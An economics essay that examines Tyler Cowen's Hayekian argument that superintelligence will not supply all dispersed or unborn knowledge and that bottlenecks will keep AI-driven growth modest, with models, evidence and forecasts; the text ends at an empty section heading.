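# Tyler Cowen's Hayekian argument about the limits of superintelligence

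## Hayek's knowledge problem and Cowen's use of it

Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University. He directs the Mercatus Center, a research institute there, and co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. He expects AI to become very capable but to change the economy slowly. He doubts that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best human experts across nearly all intellectual work, could take over the economy. Part of his case comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), who argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is spread among many people and that no single mind ever has all of it. Economists call this the knowledge problem.

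Cowen has never set out the argument in a single text. He has made it piecemeal since 2023 in lectures, podcast interviews and blog posts, some of which don't mention Hayek, so it takes some care to work out how much of the argument is Hayek's.

### The socialist calculation debate

*AI and Economic Calculation*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, starts the story in Vienna just after the First World War. The economist Otto Neurath argued there that the war had shown central planning to be feasible. He held that one authority could allocate a complex economy's resources without market prices, and that even money would become unnecessary. Ludwig von Mises replied in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He allowed that a socialist state could keep a market for consumer goods, with money in it. But he argued that where the state owns every mine, factory and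 machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices, and without prices a planner cannot find out which way of making something costs the economy least. For example, a planner choosing between a steel bridge and a concrete one can count the tonnes of each material but cannot tell from them which material other people need more.

The Polish socialist economist Oskar Lange thought this problem had a solution. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already written the equilibrium of a socialist economy as a system of simultaneous equations, whose solution is a set of prices at which supply equals demand for every good. By Lange's account, Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could in practice solve thousands of such equations. Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error instead of solving the equations on paper.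 It could start with any prices, raise those of goods in shortage, lower those of goods in surplus, and repeat. Lange assumed that this process converges. If it does, the final prices solve the equations.

Thirty years later, in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange answered that an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as an old, slow computing device that was prone to oscillate. He conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, or would need one too expensive to build, and said planners should keep the market for those. But these concessions are about the capacity of machines, which has improved a great deal since 1967.

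### The 1945 essay and the tin example

By then Hayek had given the reply that people still quote, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He agreed that if someone has all the relevant information, a given set of preferences and full knowledge of the available means, what remains is pure logic. Economists had even worked out that the marginal rate of substitution between any two goods (the rate at which a user would give up a little of one for a little of the other) must be the same in all their uses. But he denied that this was the problem a society faces, because nobody has all the information in one place. Separate people hold incomplete and often contradictory bits of it, and the problem is how to get those bits used.

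Hayek uses everyday examples, such as a shipper who makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, an estate agent who knows about short-lived opportunities, and someone who knows of a machine that stands idle part of the time. A central planner works from statistics, which have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, even though a particular decision may depend on those differences. Hayek therefore concluded that the decisions have to stay with the "man on the spot".

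This leaves a problem for Hayek, because the man on the spot knows very little about the rest of the world. Hayek's answer was prices, which he explained with the example of tin. If somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears, tin becomes more expensive. To illustrate with invented details, a cannery manager sees the new price and moves the fruit into glass jars, keeping tins for whatever has to survive rough transport. Glass then becomes more expensive too, so a brewer who used bottles reconsiders barrels. A mine owner reopens a poor seam that was unprofitable before. The scarcity has now affected the substitutes for tin, the substitutes for those substitutes and the goods made from all of them, while perhaps a handful of people know what started it. Everyone else needed to know only how much harder tin had become to get.

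A planner who wanted the same result would have to know how easily each user could do without tin. Even the cannery manager may not have known this about the cannery until the higher price made it worth working out.

Later economists turned part of this into theorems. Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) describes papers from the 1970s and 1980s on the "informational efficiency" of competitive markets. These papers made precise the idea that markets require less information from each participant, an advantage that does not depend on anyone's computing power.

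### Two readings of Hayek

Whether a vastly better computer would help with Hayek's knowledge problem depends on how one reads him. On the computational reading, there is too much data to process, so better machines help. The objection that Lange attributed to Hayek and Robbins is of this kind, and it weakens as hardware improves. On the epistemic reading, much of the knowledge is not available as data. Processing power alone does not help, because either the people who have the knowledge cannot put it into words, or nobody has it until competition brings it out.

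Hayek's texts give some support to both. In the 1945 essay he called it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the information could arrive at the market's solution. He went further in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), where he granted that a market produces less than people could produce if all the knowledge anyone had or could acquire were at one central point, ready to go into a computer. He thought that nobody had a way to supply a computer with all that knowledge, not that a computer that had it would do worse than the market.

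One reason is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, such as a craftsman's feel for a material. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. The word "tacit" does not occur in the 1945 essay, and most of the essay's examples are not tacit. The shipper could say which steamer is half empty. His knowledge is local and short-lived, which is a serious problem for a planner who works from yearly statistics but a much smaller one for a planner with a sensor in every hold. Hayek made the stronger claim in the lecture, where he said that a person's skills consist largely in an ability to notice certain conditions, rather than in knowledge he could recite in detail or report to a government agency. People can use that ability effectively only when they can learn from the market which goods are in demand and how urgently.

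The lecture's main point is that competition has to discover which goods are scarce, how valuable they are, and even which things are goods at all. Hayek compared markets to races and examinations, which nobody would hold if everyone knew in advance who would win. If he is right, the planner's problem goes deeper than tacit skill, because some of the numbers that Lange's computer needed do not yet exist when the planner asks for them.

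Hayek admitted that nobody can measure how well competition discovers facts in the cases that matter, since the person measuring would have to know the facts beforehand. People can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that do not, and he thought the history of civilization strongly favored competition. But none of the planners in that history had machines like today's, so it is weaker evidence about planning by AI than about planning by government ministries.

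Several recent writers on AI take the epistemic reading. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) noted that the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s did not come from any failure by Stalin to compute the right allocations. He reads Hayek as concerned mainly with adaptation to change, and therefore with the creation of information as much as its use. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek for the view that central planning fails because of the nature of productive knowledge, however intelligent the planner is. DBx (2026), who writes on the blog Cafe Hayek, quoted the company and added that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can.

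The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) disagree with them in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They separate the two obstacles, crediting Hayek with the point that local knowledge cannot be transferred and Herbert Simon with the point that human minds can process only so much. They argue that AI weakens both obstacles. If they are right about local knowledge, switching from the computational to the epistemic reading does not rescue Hayek's conclusion.

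### How Cowen reads Hayek

Cowen first read Hayek's collection *Individualism and Economic Order* at 14, according to *What I Learned from Hayek*, a Marginal Revolution University page for one of his teaching videos. In *GOAT*, his 2023 book on who was the greatest economist of all time, he rates Hayek's three best articles above any other economist's three best. He learned from Hayek to see the economy as a discovery problem. Economists spend their careers maximizing something under known constraints, and he thinks many have come to mistake the economy for an engineering problem.

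The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tested this in an interview published in January 2024. Computer scientists have found that computing a general equilibrium, the set of prices that balances every market at once, is intractable. Cowen told Patel that the market does not find this equilibrium, only "something that gets us into the next day". He said that wealth does not fall, not everyone quits, the worst new businesses disappear fairly quickly, and people carry on from there. He added that the result does not worry him about planning either, because successful planning does not work by solving equations. His example was Singapore's public hospitals, which seem to do well because the people running them care about doing a good job.

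This means Cowen's argument does not rest on the computational reading at all, so he cannot tell AI developers that the equations are too hard for their machines, and solving the equations would do little to rebut him.

Patel also raised Amazon as an apparent example of successful central planning. Cowen disagreed, crediting Amazon's success to the market because a firm always makes contracts there and faces its checks. He even described the later Soviet Union as a very bad decentralized system, run by managers who looked after their own rents. Patel asked why government production could not then count as part of the market too, and Cowen granted that it sometimes does. His position is consistent, but it makes the thesis harder to test. If successful planners are counted as markets and failed ones as decentralized systems, few cases could count against Hayek.

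Cowen only partly agrees with Hayek about prices. In the Arrow–Debreu model, the standard mathematical model of general equilibrium, the price is a sufficient statistic, a number that contains everything a buyer or seller needs to know about the rest of the economy. Cowen said that real prices are not sufficient statistics, and that people in markets also watch quantities, the speed of reactions and the terms of a deal. He thinks Hayek saw this at some times and forgot it at others, and Hayek's 1945 essay supports that reading. In one passage Hayek describes producers watching a few pointers, as an engineer watches dials. In another he says that when quoted prices are rigid, much of the adjustment happens through the other terms of the contract.

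Sometimes the Hayekian argument fails outright, and here Cowen's example was a country at the bottom of the queue for Indian vaccines during the Covid pandemic. The price of a good reflects what the last unit is worth to its buyers. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a country buys ten million doses at $5 each. The last dose goes to a healthy young adult and is worth about $5. The first million go to the very old and are worth $1,000 each. If *v(q)* is the value of the *q*-th dose, *p* the price and *Q* the number bought, then losing the whole supply costs the country

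$$\int_0^Q \big(v(q) - p\big)\,dq$$

The first million doses alone contribute $995 million to that sum, and a buyer who looks only at the $5 price sees none of it. Economists call the values of these earlier units inframarginal. Cowen described the episode to Patel as the market failing. But someone who collected information beyond the price could have done better than the market, and nothing in Cowen's account rules out a machine doing the same.

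Cowen makes two further criticisms of Hayek, both about science. In *GOAT*, he says Hayek conceded too much in 1945 by allowing that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge. Science, he argues, also relies on knowledge that nobody can store in a central location, such as a microbiologist's intuitions about what is under the microscope or a good economist's instinctive distrust of some regressions. But Cowen thinks Hayek was too hard on "scientism", Hayek's term of abuse for social science that copies the methods of the natural sciences. Cowen would rather have the Federal Reserve's staff use imperfect statistical tools than none.

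### What Cowen has said about AI, and when

Cowen gave a lecture called *Economics, Hayek, and Large Language Models* at the London School of Economics on 6 June 2023, as part of the school's Hayek Programme. The announcement included the question of whether Polanyi's inarticulable knowledge now matters more or less. According to an attendee's short notes, *Tyler Cowen: Hayek lecture on economics, AI and large language models*, Cowen said that central planning will get harder and that decentralized systems are hard to take over.

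In the interview with Patel seven months later, Cowen doubted that developers could keep getting answers to the deepest problems by making a model more intelligent. He called this "a Hayekian point" and reproduced the exchange on his blog in *My new podcast with Dwarkesh Patel*.

Cowen's emphasis then shifted to bottlenecks. In another interview with Patel, in January 2025, he argued that as intelligence becomes plentiful, the other constraints in the system bind harder. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025), written on 3 February, sets out the argument in nine numbered points. It appeals to slow sectors, human bottlenecks and the history of technology, and does not name Hayek. He repeated the bottleneck argument to *The Economist* that summer, and the passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) does not name Hayek either.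 In February 2026, on the podcast EconTalk (Hoover Institution, 2026), he still expected new drug ideas to have to go through trials and regulators. His biggest worry had become that AI might make governance worse.

These statements contain three claims. The knowledge claim is that greater intelligence will not by itself supply all the knowledge an economy or a science lacks, because some of it is dispersed or tacit and some may not exist. The growth claim is that AI will speed up economic growth only modestly, because slower inputs and sectors will hold it back. The control claim is that even a superintelligence would struggle to take over an economy that nobody runs from the centre.

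Cowen himself ties the knowledge claim to Hayek. In the attendee's notes, the control claim also draws on Hayek, along with Adam Smith and a separate point about the physical world. The growth claim has other sources, mainly William Baumol's work on cost disease (the rising share of spending that goes to sectors with slow productivity growth) and the O-ring model, in which the weakest performer sets the quality of the whole product. Proof that AI can collect tacit knowledge would therefore answer the knowledge claim and might weaken the control claim, but it would leave most of the February 2025 post unaffected.

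## Whether more intelligence can supply the missing knowledge

### The legibility argument

In January 2024, when OpenAI's best model was GPT-4, Patel asked Cowen what GPT-6 or GPT-7 would be like. Cowen did not know how much smarter such models could get, and thought the real gains might come from fitting models into people's work. He doubted that developers could keep raising models' intelligence past GPT-5.5 or so and get a theory that unites general relativity (Einstein's account of gravity) with quantum mechanics (which describes matter at the smallest scales). Physicists have sought such a theory for decades.

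Cowen came back to this near the end of the interview. He granted that it would be odd, from a technical standpoint, if scaling up models stopped working. But he thought parts of the world may not be legible, meaning that nobody can come to understand them by applying more intelligence. In physics, people may already have reached the frontier, and there may be no final layer where the two theories fit together. If so, no amount of training would produce an AI that finds one. He added that a lot of the world may be like this, so he was unsure what the net returns to smarter AI would be.

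The argument depends mostly on how much "a lot of the world" covers. An economy can grow without a theory of quantum gravity, so the argument matters to growth only if diseases or materials are illegible too, and Cowen's example both times was from physics. The claim is also hard to test. When an AI fails at a problem, an outsider can't tell from the failure alone whether the problem has no answer or the AI isn't smart enough. A success refutes the claim only for that problem.

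Cowen called this a Hayekian point, but it differs from what Hayek argued. Hayek wrote about dispersed knowledge, which somebody already has, as the shipper does. In an illegible universe, the answers are hidden from everybody, and no price or market will reveal them. AI might collect all the dispersed knowledge without solving Cowen's problem. In both arguments, intelligence is not always the scarce input.

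Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, called this "superintelligence denialism" in 2024. He took Cowen to mean that intelligence cannot go far beyond that of a generally smart human, except perhaps in speed, and connected this with Cowen's view that very intelligent people are overrated. Joy, who quotes the reply on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, read Cowen more literally, as saying that the universe may not be legible to our kind of intelligence. The interview mostly supports Joy's reading, since Cowen expected scaling to continue and AI to get further in science than people have. But he also said that a "GPT Eleven" does not make sense as a creature if the universe is not that legible, which is close to what Mowshowitz objected to.

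Joy also quotes a YouTube commenter who thought Cowen was right that intelligence is not enough but wrong about why. The commenter argued that the universe behaves consistently, so a consistent theory must exist, but there may be endlessly many ways to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics, and physicists need data to tell which one is correct. The first claim is doubtful, because a consistent universe need not have a theory that anyone can find. The point about data is stronger, because if several theories fit every observation so far, a smarter physicist can design a better experiment but still has to run it. This resembles Hayek's view of competition, in which people learn which goods are valuable by trying to sell them.

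### Billions of copies

Patel used Hayek's reasoning to argue against Cowen. Developers can run billions of copies of a model. If those copies worked and talked with each other, each could pick up its own tacit knowledge, and the resulting decentralized order might be far more powerful than any single model. On this view, a Hayekian should expect more from AI, since Hayek credited markets' success to how they connect many limited minds.

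Cowen accepted much of this. He had just predicted that AI agents would build markets among themselves, with their own currencies and property rights, and he agreed that networks of AIs would be "super productive". But he thought that bottlenecks would remain in human behaviour, law and regulation, and that nobody yet knows what tacit knowledge means for an AI. An AI may have none by definition, because everything in it is stored as numbers that anyone can copy, or it may have a great deal, because even the makers of GPT-4 cannot tell how it works. Cowen thought the whole discussion of tacit knowledge needed to be reworked.

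The difference matters for Patel's argument because a developer can copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without understanding them, while a craftsman needs years to pass on a skill. Knowledge inside an AI can therefore be tacit in Polanyi's sense and still be easy to transfer. People's tacit knowledge has nearly always been hard to transfer, and Hayek's argument requires only that difficulty.

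Cowen has since written more favourably about knowledge that people cannot interpret. *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna, quotes his 2026 monograph on the marginal revolution in economics. Cowen writes there that the builders of language models mostly ignored linguists and philosophers, yet produced much better models of language and reasoning than almost anyone had expected. He considers this a new way of understanding some of the most complex human systems. The blogger asks how it can count as understanding when people do not understand how the language models work either. If being able to predict and use a system is enough, though, then a new method has succeeded with language, which had resisted explicit theory, and it might also succeed with other parts of the world that look illegible.

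Later in the 2024 interview, Patel tried a cruder version of the argument. He said that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, but if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty, science should still go much further than humans alone would take it. Cowen agreed that it would go further. But he said that China, India and South Korea had already brought a great deal of scientific talent into the world economy without raising productivity growth. He thought that at some point billions of copies "probably won't matter" and the quality of the best model will, along with how well people integrate it into other systems. Patel answered that if the best model matters so much, a better one should bring larger gains. Cowen suggested a hundred copies of the mathematician John von Neumann as an analogy, and called the likely result excellent but not extraordinary.

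### When headquarters should own the café

Patel's copies would add new knowledge to the economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what happens to the local knowledge people already have once AI can collect it. They adapt a standard theory of the firm in which ownership matters because no contract can cover every contingency. The owner of an asset decides what happens to it in cases the contract doesn't cover, and so has a stronger position when the parties divide the proceeds.

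Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. First the parties settle who owns the cafés. Then each invests effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally they divide the surplus by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. The two managers cannot team up without headquarters.

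There are six possible orders. In two of them a given manager joins last and adds to the full group. In one, the manager joins headquarters alone. In the other three, headquarters has not yet arrived, so the manager adds only what he can produce by himself. Let *g* be the marginal value of the manager's effort in the full group, and *m* its marginal value when he works with headquarters and one café. A manager who owns his café then gains, for each extra unit of effort,

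$$\frac{g}{3} + \frac{m}{6} + \frac{\alpha m}{2}$$

Here *α*, between 0 and 1, is the share of *m* that he could realize without headquarters. If headquarters owns both cafés, he has nothing to work with on his own and the last term disappears. But headquarters can now coordinate the two cafés, which multiplies *m* by a factor *λ* of at least 1, and the manager gains

$$\frac{g}{3} + \frac{\lambda m}{6}$$

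The second expression is larger when *λ* > 1 + 3*α*. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold central ownership is certain to produce more. If a manager could realize half the value alone, coordination would have to multiply it by more than 2.5. Central ownership can also produce more below the threshold.

Hayek's case applies when running a café requires knowledge that only its manager has and cannot hand over. Suppose headquarters owns both cafés and is working with the first manager. They cannot use the second café without the second manager's knowledge. The factor *λ* therefore drops out of the manager's return, and headquarters has the same incentives whoever owns the buildings. The managers still invest more when they own their cafés, because what they learn about local tastes also raises what they could earn if they fell out with headquarters.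 In this case local ownership produces more, however large the gains from coordination would have been.

AI changes this through two channels. The first is codification, which turns the manager's knowledge into something headquarters can store and copy. If AI can do this, the earlier comparison between *λ* and 1 + 3*α* applies again. Local control then no longer wins automatically, but it can still win. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that headquarters' knowledge might become easier to send to the cafés, which could make local control workable where it was not before. They still expect headquarters to win wherever the cafés depend heavily on each other.

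The second channel is processing capacity. Suppose a chain has *N* similar cafés and headquarters can keep track of only *K* of them at once. Central ownership is then sure to produce more if

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.2, a headquarters that can follow ten cafés needs coordination to multiply the value of effort by about 12, while one that can follow all 100 needs a factor of only a little over 1.2. Greater processing capacity can therefore make a very large difference if the first channel has already made the knowledge transferable.

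They cite evidence from well before modern AI. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields ran software that told each store when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers began deciding what each store would stock. These cases show that headquarters can take over some decisions Hayek would have left to the "man on the spot". But a store's sales records are among the easiest local knowledge to collect. The two economists also cite the growth of retail chains, which could have happened for reasons unrelated to information.

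Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some knowledge and decisions to stay dispersed. People still have an advantage in dexterity and in reading faces and voices. Rare situations leave too little data to learn from, and some people's preferences are too idiosyncratic to predict. Even an economy run wholly by AI would leave some decisions at the edge, because signals take time to travel and a Mars rover cannot wait for instructions from Earth. Laws may require a human decision-maker, and people may want one in any case. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the exceptions caused by AI's limits to shrink as it improves, but they allow that local decisions may work better in times of turbulence and innovation. That is a large concession, since adapting to change was the problem Hayek cared about most.

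The model also has just one headquarters and no rival chain that might open nearby with a better idea. An owner could use it to choose which decisions to take away from a café manager, but it cannot show whether an economy could do without competing chains. Cowen counts even Amazon as part of the market, so he could accept every result in the paper and still reject central planning.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

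Hayekians reply that some of the missing knowledge is in nobody's head, so there is nothing to codify. Peter Boettke (Cowen's colleague at George Mason) and Giguère argue in *Markets and Machines* that even AI cannot replace the market's process of discovery. *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay from Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists, develops the argument with cases and explicitly disputes both Mowshowitz and the Brynjolfsson–Hitzig paper.

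The economist Israel Kirzner gives the example of a mother who pays a travelling salesman five dollars for a toy for her teething child, then sees that it consists of marbles in a clear plastic container. She could have made it in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had not noticed what she could do with them. Kirzner argues that a planner with complete data could be in the same position. This seems a weak case against AI in particular, since a machine could search known facts for unnoticed uses far more persistently than a tired parent.

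The Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979, is a better case. The company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and guessed that they would want something smaller. According to the Cosmos Institute, no data on what consumers said they wanted could have produced the Walkman, since people wanted it partly because it existed. If that is right, a planner in 1978 could have known everything that everyone knew and still not have known that the Walkman would sell.

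But this shows only that someone had to make the product and sell it, not that a human had to do it. An AI could also notice the stereos on the beach, make a guess and put a product on the market, and a billion AIs could make a great many guesses. The argument is strong against a planner who wants to skip the trial, but much weaker against Patel's decentralized order of AIs, which would run its own trials. Those trials would still take as long as buyers take to decide.

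The essay also defends the older idea of tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words. A bank manager senses that something is wrong with a business owner who wants a loan extended, but could not list the cues. A developer might train a model on recordings of such meetings, but a person must first choose what to record, and that choice already draws on the judgment the model is meant to learn. The Cosmos Institute admits that Polanyi thought studying theory could not replace a driver's skill, and that cars now drive themselves. It answers that driving is mostly perception and movement, while the manager interprets people and has her own reputation at stake. That may be right, but defenders of tacit knowledge would once have counted driving among the skills machines could not acquire.

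### Evidence from customer support and mathematics

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an earlier study as evidence that AI can extract tacit know-how. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let the economists compare agents who had the assistant with those who didn't have it yet. During customer chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could ignore. Its developers had trained it on past chats, including those of the most successful agents.

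Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents became both faster and better. The best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly, as would be expected if the assistant mostly suggested methods they already used. Assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience.

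The best agents' skill was already in the transcripts, so nobody had to ask them to explain what they did. This is good evidence against the view that tacit knowledge can never leave the person who has it. But the setting was favourable, because the whole job took place in text, the same problems kept coming up, and the company could measure success. The bank manager's meeting has none of these features. When the company changes its product, somebody still has to work out the first good answers before an assistant can pass them on.

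The mathematics results of 2026 test the other half of the knowledge claim, that extra intelligence soon stops helping. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reports that the release fully solves 63% of the 372 and solves special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results come with a complete certificate from Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. Only 78 are counterexamples, so the model did much more than look for counterexamples. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

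Then on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The announcement was four pages long, according to Pagel (2026) in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, and the formal proof is a Lean archive of 17 million lines.

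These results are strong evidence against an early ceiling. In 2024 Cowen could reasonably wonder whether models much beyond GPT-5 would solve deep problems that people had failed to solve, and such models have since solved some in mathematics. The roughly 3,600 problems missing from OpenAI's release are only weak evidence for his view, because the next model may solve many of them.

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a note from the mathematician Roman Sauer that also bears on dispersed knowledge. Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing one geometric object with another from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model had applied one specialist's method where other specialists had not, but Sauer had published the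 method, so anyone could read it.

Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, the July 2026 text in which the company appeals to Hayek, names chess and mathematics as fields where intelligence alone is enough. In both, people can state the goal exactly, the goal does not change, and no relevant facts are hidden from the player. A proof also needs no new measurements, whereas a theory of quantum gravity might. A shopkeeper rearranging the shelves has several goals at once and knows things about the customers that nobody has written down. The company sells tools for customizing AI models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the distinction is sound, and it limits what mathematics can show about an economy.

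The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he had no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once mathematicians understood them, and he added that people could also let AI understand and apply them.

There is less evidence from open-ended work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

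The rejections fit Cowen's claim in *GOAT* that nobody can store scientists' intuitions in a central place. An equally good explanation is that the agents were not yet good enough at research, and the repeat tests should help show which is right. If newer models pass even though nobody has found a way to write those intuitions down, either the models learned them from examples, as the support assistant did, or good research needed them less than Cowen thought.

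## Whether bottlenecks will keep growth slow

Cowen could accept all the 2026 results in mathematics and still expect slow growth. In *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, an interview published earlier that year by the AI company Sana, its founder, Joel Hellermark, asked Cowen about the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. Cowen expected AI to solve many of them, but he doubted that the solutions would raise living standards much until people turned them into "stuff", which takes regulation, testing and public trust.

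### How the bottlenecks work

Cowen's February 2025 post begins with cost disease. The usual example is a string quartet, which needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's day. Factory workers have become far more productive since then and their wages have risen, so musicians have to be paid more too or they will leave for other jobs. Concerts become expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying them, a growing share of spending goes to a service whose productivity hardly improves.

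Cowen told Patel that government consumption was perhaps 18% of the American economy, healthcare almost 20% and education 6 or 7%, and that nonprofits brought the total to about half. He thought it would take some 30 years to replace the organizations in these sectors that fail to use AI. These figures were guesses, and the categories overlap, since governments run most schools and many hospitals are nonprofits. In 2026 he put the sluggish sectors at 40 to 50% of the economy.

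A small model shows why a sluggish half matters so much. Suppose output *Y* depends equally on a sector *A* that uses AI well and a sector *B* that does not:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}B^{-1}\right)^{-1}$$

This formula has an elasticity of substitution of one half. The elasticity measures how easily one input or good can replace another, and when it is below one, the scarcer of the two limits output. When *A* and *B* are both 1, output is 1. Raising only *A* to 10 increases output to about 1.82, and no increase in *A* alone can raise it above 2. Raising both to 10 increases output to 10.

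The same numbers also produce cost disease. If each sector earns, per unit, what its last unit adds to total output, the tenfold rise in *A* raises *B*'s share of spending from 50% to 91%. After that, a 10% improvement in *B* adds about 9% to output, while doubling *A* again adds only 5%.

Drug approval is Cowen's example of a bottleneck within a single process. If AI produces ten times as many good drug ideas, he argues, the limit becomes how fast the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. By 2026 he was also stressing experiments as a bottleneck, and he thought millions of people would be employed to test the AIs' ideas. But a laboratory can learn more from the same number of experiments if AI helps choose them. Similarly, better drug candidates would bring more approvals from the same number of trials, because most drugs that enter trials fail.

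Cowen also uses Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all go right, and AI does nine of them with 99% reliability each while a person does the tenth with 70%. The project succeeds 64% of the time, and making the AI perfect raises that only to 70%. Cowen expects people to become the weakest performers wherever AI is strong, so that most of a better model's extra intelligence is wasted when it works with them.

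The same arithmetic gives firms a strong reason to replace the person with AI. If the AI did the tenth step as reliably as the others, the project would succeed 90% of the time. Hellermark made this point about call centres, where AI agents may soon work without human help. Cowen agreed that call centres would be much more fully automated in less than ten years, but said they are a small part of the economy. He expected people to stay involved in most of the economy for another 20 or 30 years, partly because someone has to do physical work and accept legal liability, and the strength of the O-ring argument depends on whether he is right.

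His argument from wages is weaker. People with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests to Cowen that more intelligence would not raise productivity dramatically. But the wage data cover only the human range of intelligence, and wages leave out benefits to others, such as what an inventor's idea is worth to everyone who copies it. Cowen told Patel that success takes a rare combination of strengths, and that IQ is only one of them. Patel replied that AIs could be conscientious as well as smart. Cowen strongly agreed that they would be both, but did not change his forecast.

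Cowen's last argument comes from the history of technology. Electricity took up to forty years to spread. He expects AI to spread faster, but he trusts researchers who study diffusion more than AI developers to judge how much faster. He notes that growth in North America has rarely been far from 2% a year, despite enormous changes in technology. He admits that he can't explain why growth has been so steady, and he warns against confidence in any forecast far from 2% by someone who can't explain it either.

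### The half-point forecast

Cowen forecasts that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point. He called this "very much a guess" in February 2025 and repeated the forecast in January 2026. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reports that he used it again in a keynote on 21 May, where he spoke of growth rising from about 2% to about 2.5%.

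As a precedent, Cowen told Hellermark that better software and inventory management raised American productivity growth by about half a percentage point between 1995 and 1998. He said AI is much better than that software, but the bottleneck is how people adopt and use it. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) credits broadband internet with about one percentage point of American growth in the late 1990s, so the same period could support a forecast twice as high.

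Cowen told Patel that an extra half a percentage point of annual growth makes "an enormous difference" over 30 to 40 years. Growth of 2.5% instead of 2% leaves output about 16% higher after 30 years and 22% higher after 40. An economy growing at 2% would reach the same output seven to ten years later. The gain is worthwhile, and Cowen thinks it would be enough to fix the American budget deficit, but it is hard to call it transformative.

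Most of the enormous difference must therefore come from things that GDP misses. One is leisure. An employee who used to spend four hours on a memo can write it in ten minutes with AI and take the rest of the time off. Another is new goods. Nobody can buy a cure for pancreatic cancer today at any price, so when one arrives, statisticians will have no sensible way to measure how much its price fell. Cowen expects that within about 40 years medicine will cure almost everything that kills people. If he is right, the future will be nearly as radical as many people he disagrees with expect, although they would still be wrong about GDP.

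A sluggish half of the economy does not by itself lead to half a point. The two-sector formula limits the *level* of output, while growth depends on how quickly the economy approaches that limit. If AI doubled output over ten years, it would add about 7 points a year to growth. Over 30 years it would add 2.3 points, and only a doubling that took about 140 years would add half a point. So Cowen needs either very slow adoption, even in the fast half, or a lower elasticity. For an elasticity *σ* below one, unlimited progress in half the economy multiplies output by at most

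$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

This is about 1.19 when *σ* is 0.2, 2 when it is 0.5, and 16 when it is 0.8. The growth economist Charles Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, argues that "weak links", tasks that machines cannot yet do, will slow any acceleration. The blog Conversable Economist reports one of his illustrations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives the same figure when *σ* is 0.2. Spread over 35 years, that gain adds about half a point a year, which is Cowen's number.

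But economists disagree about the elasticity. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 but cites estimates both below and above one, and the ceiling disappears if the elasticity is one or higher.

### More workers in every sector

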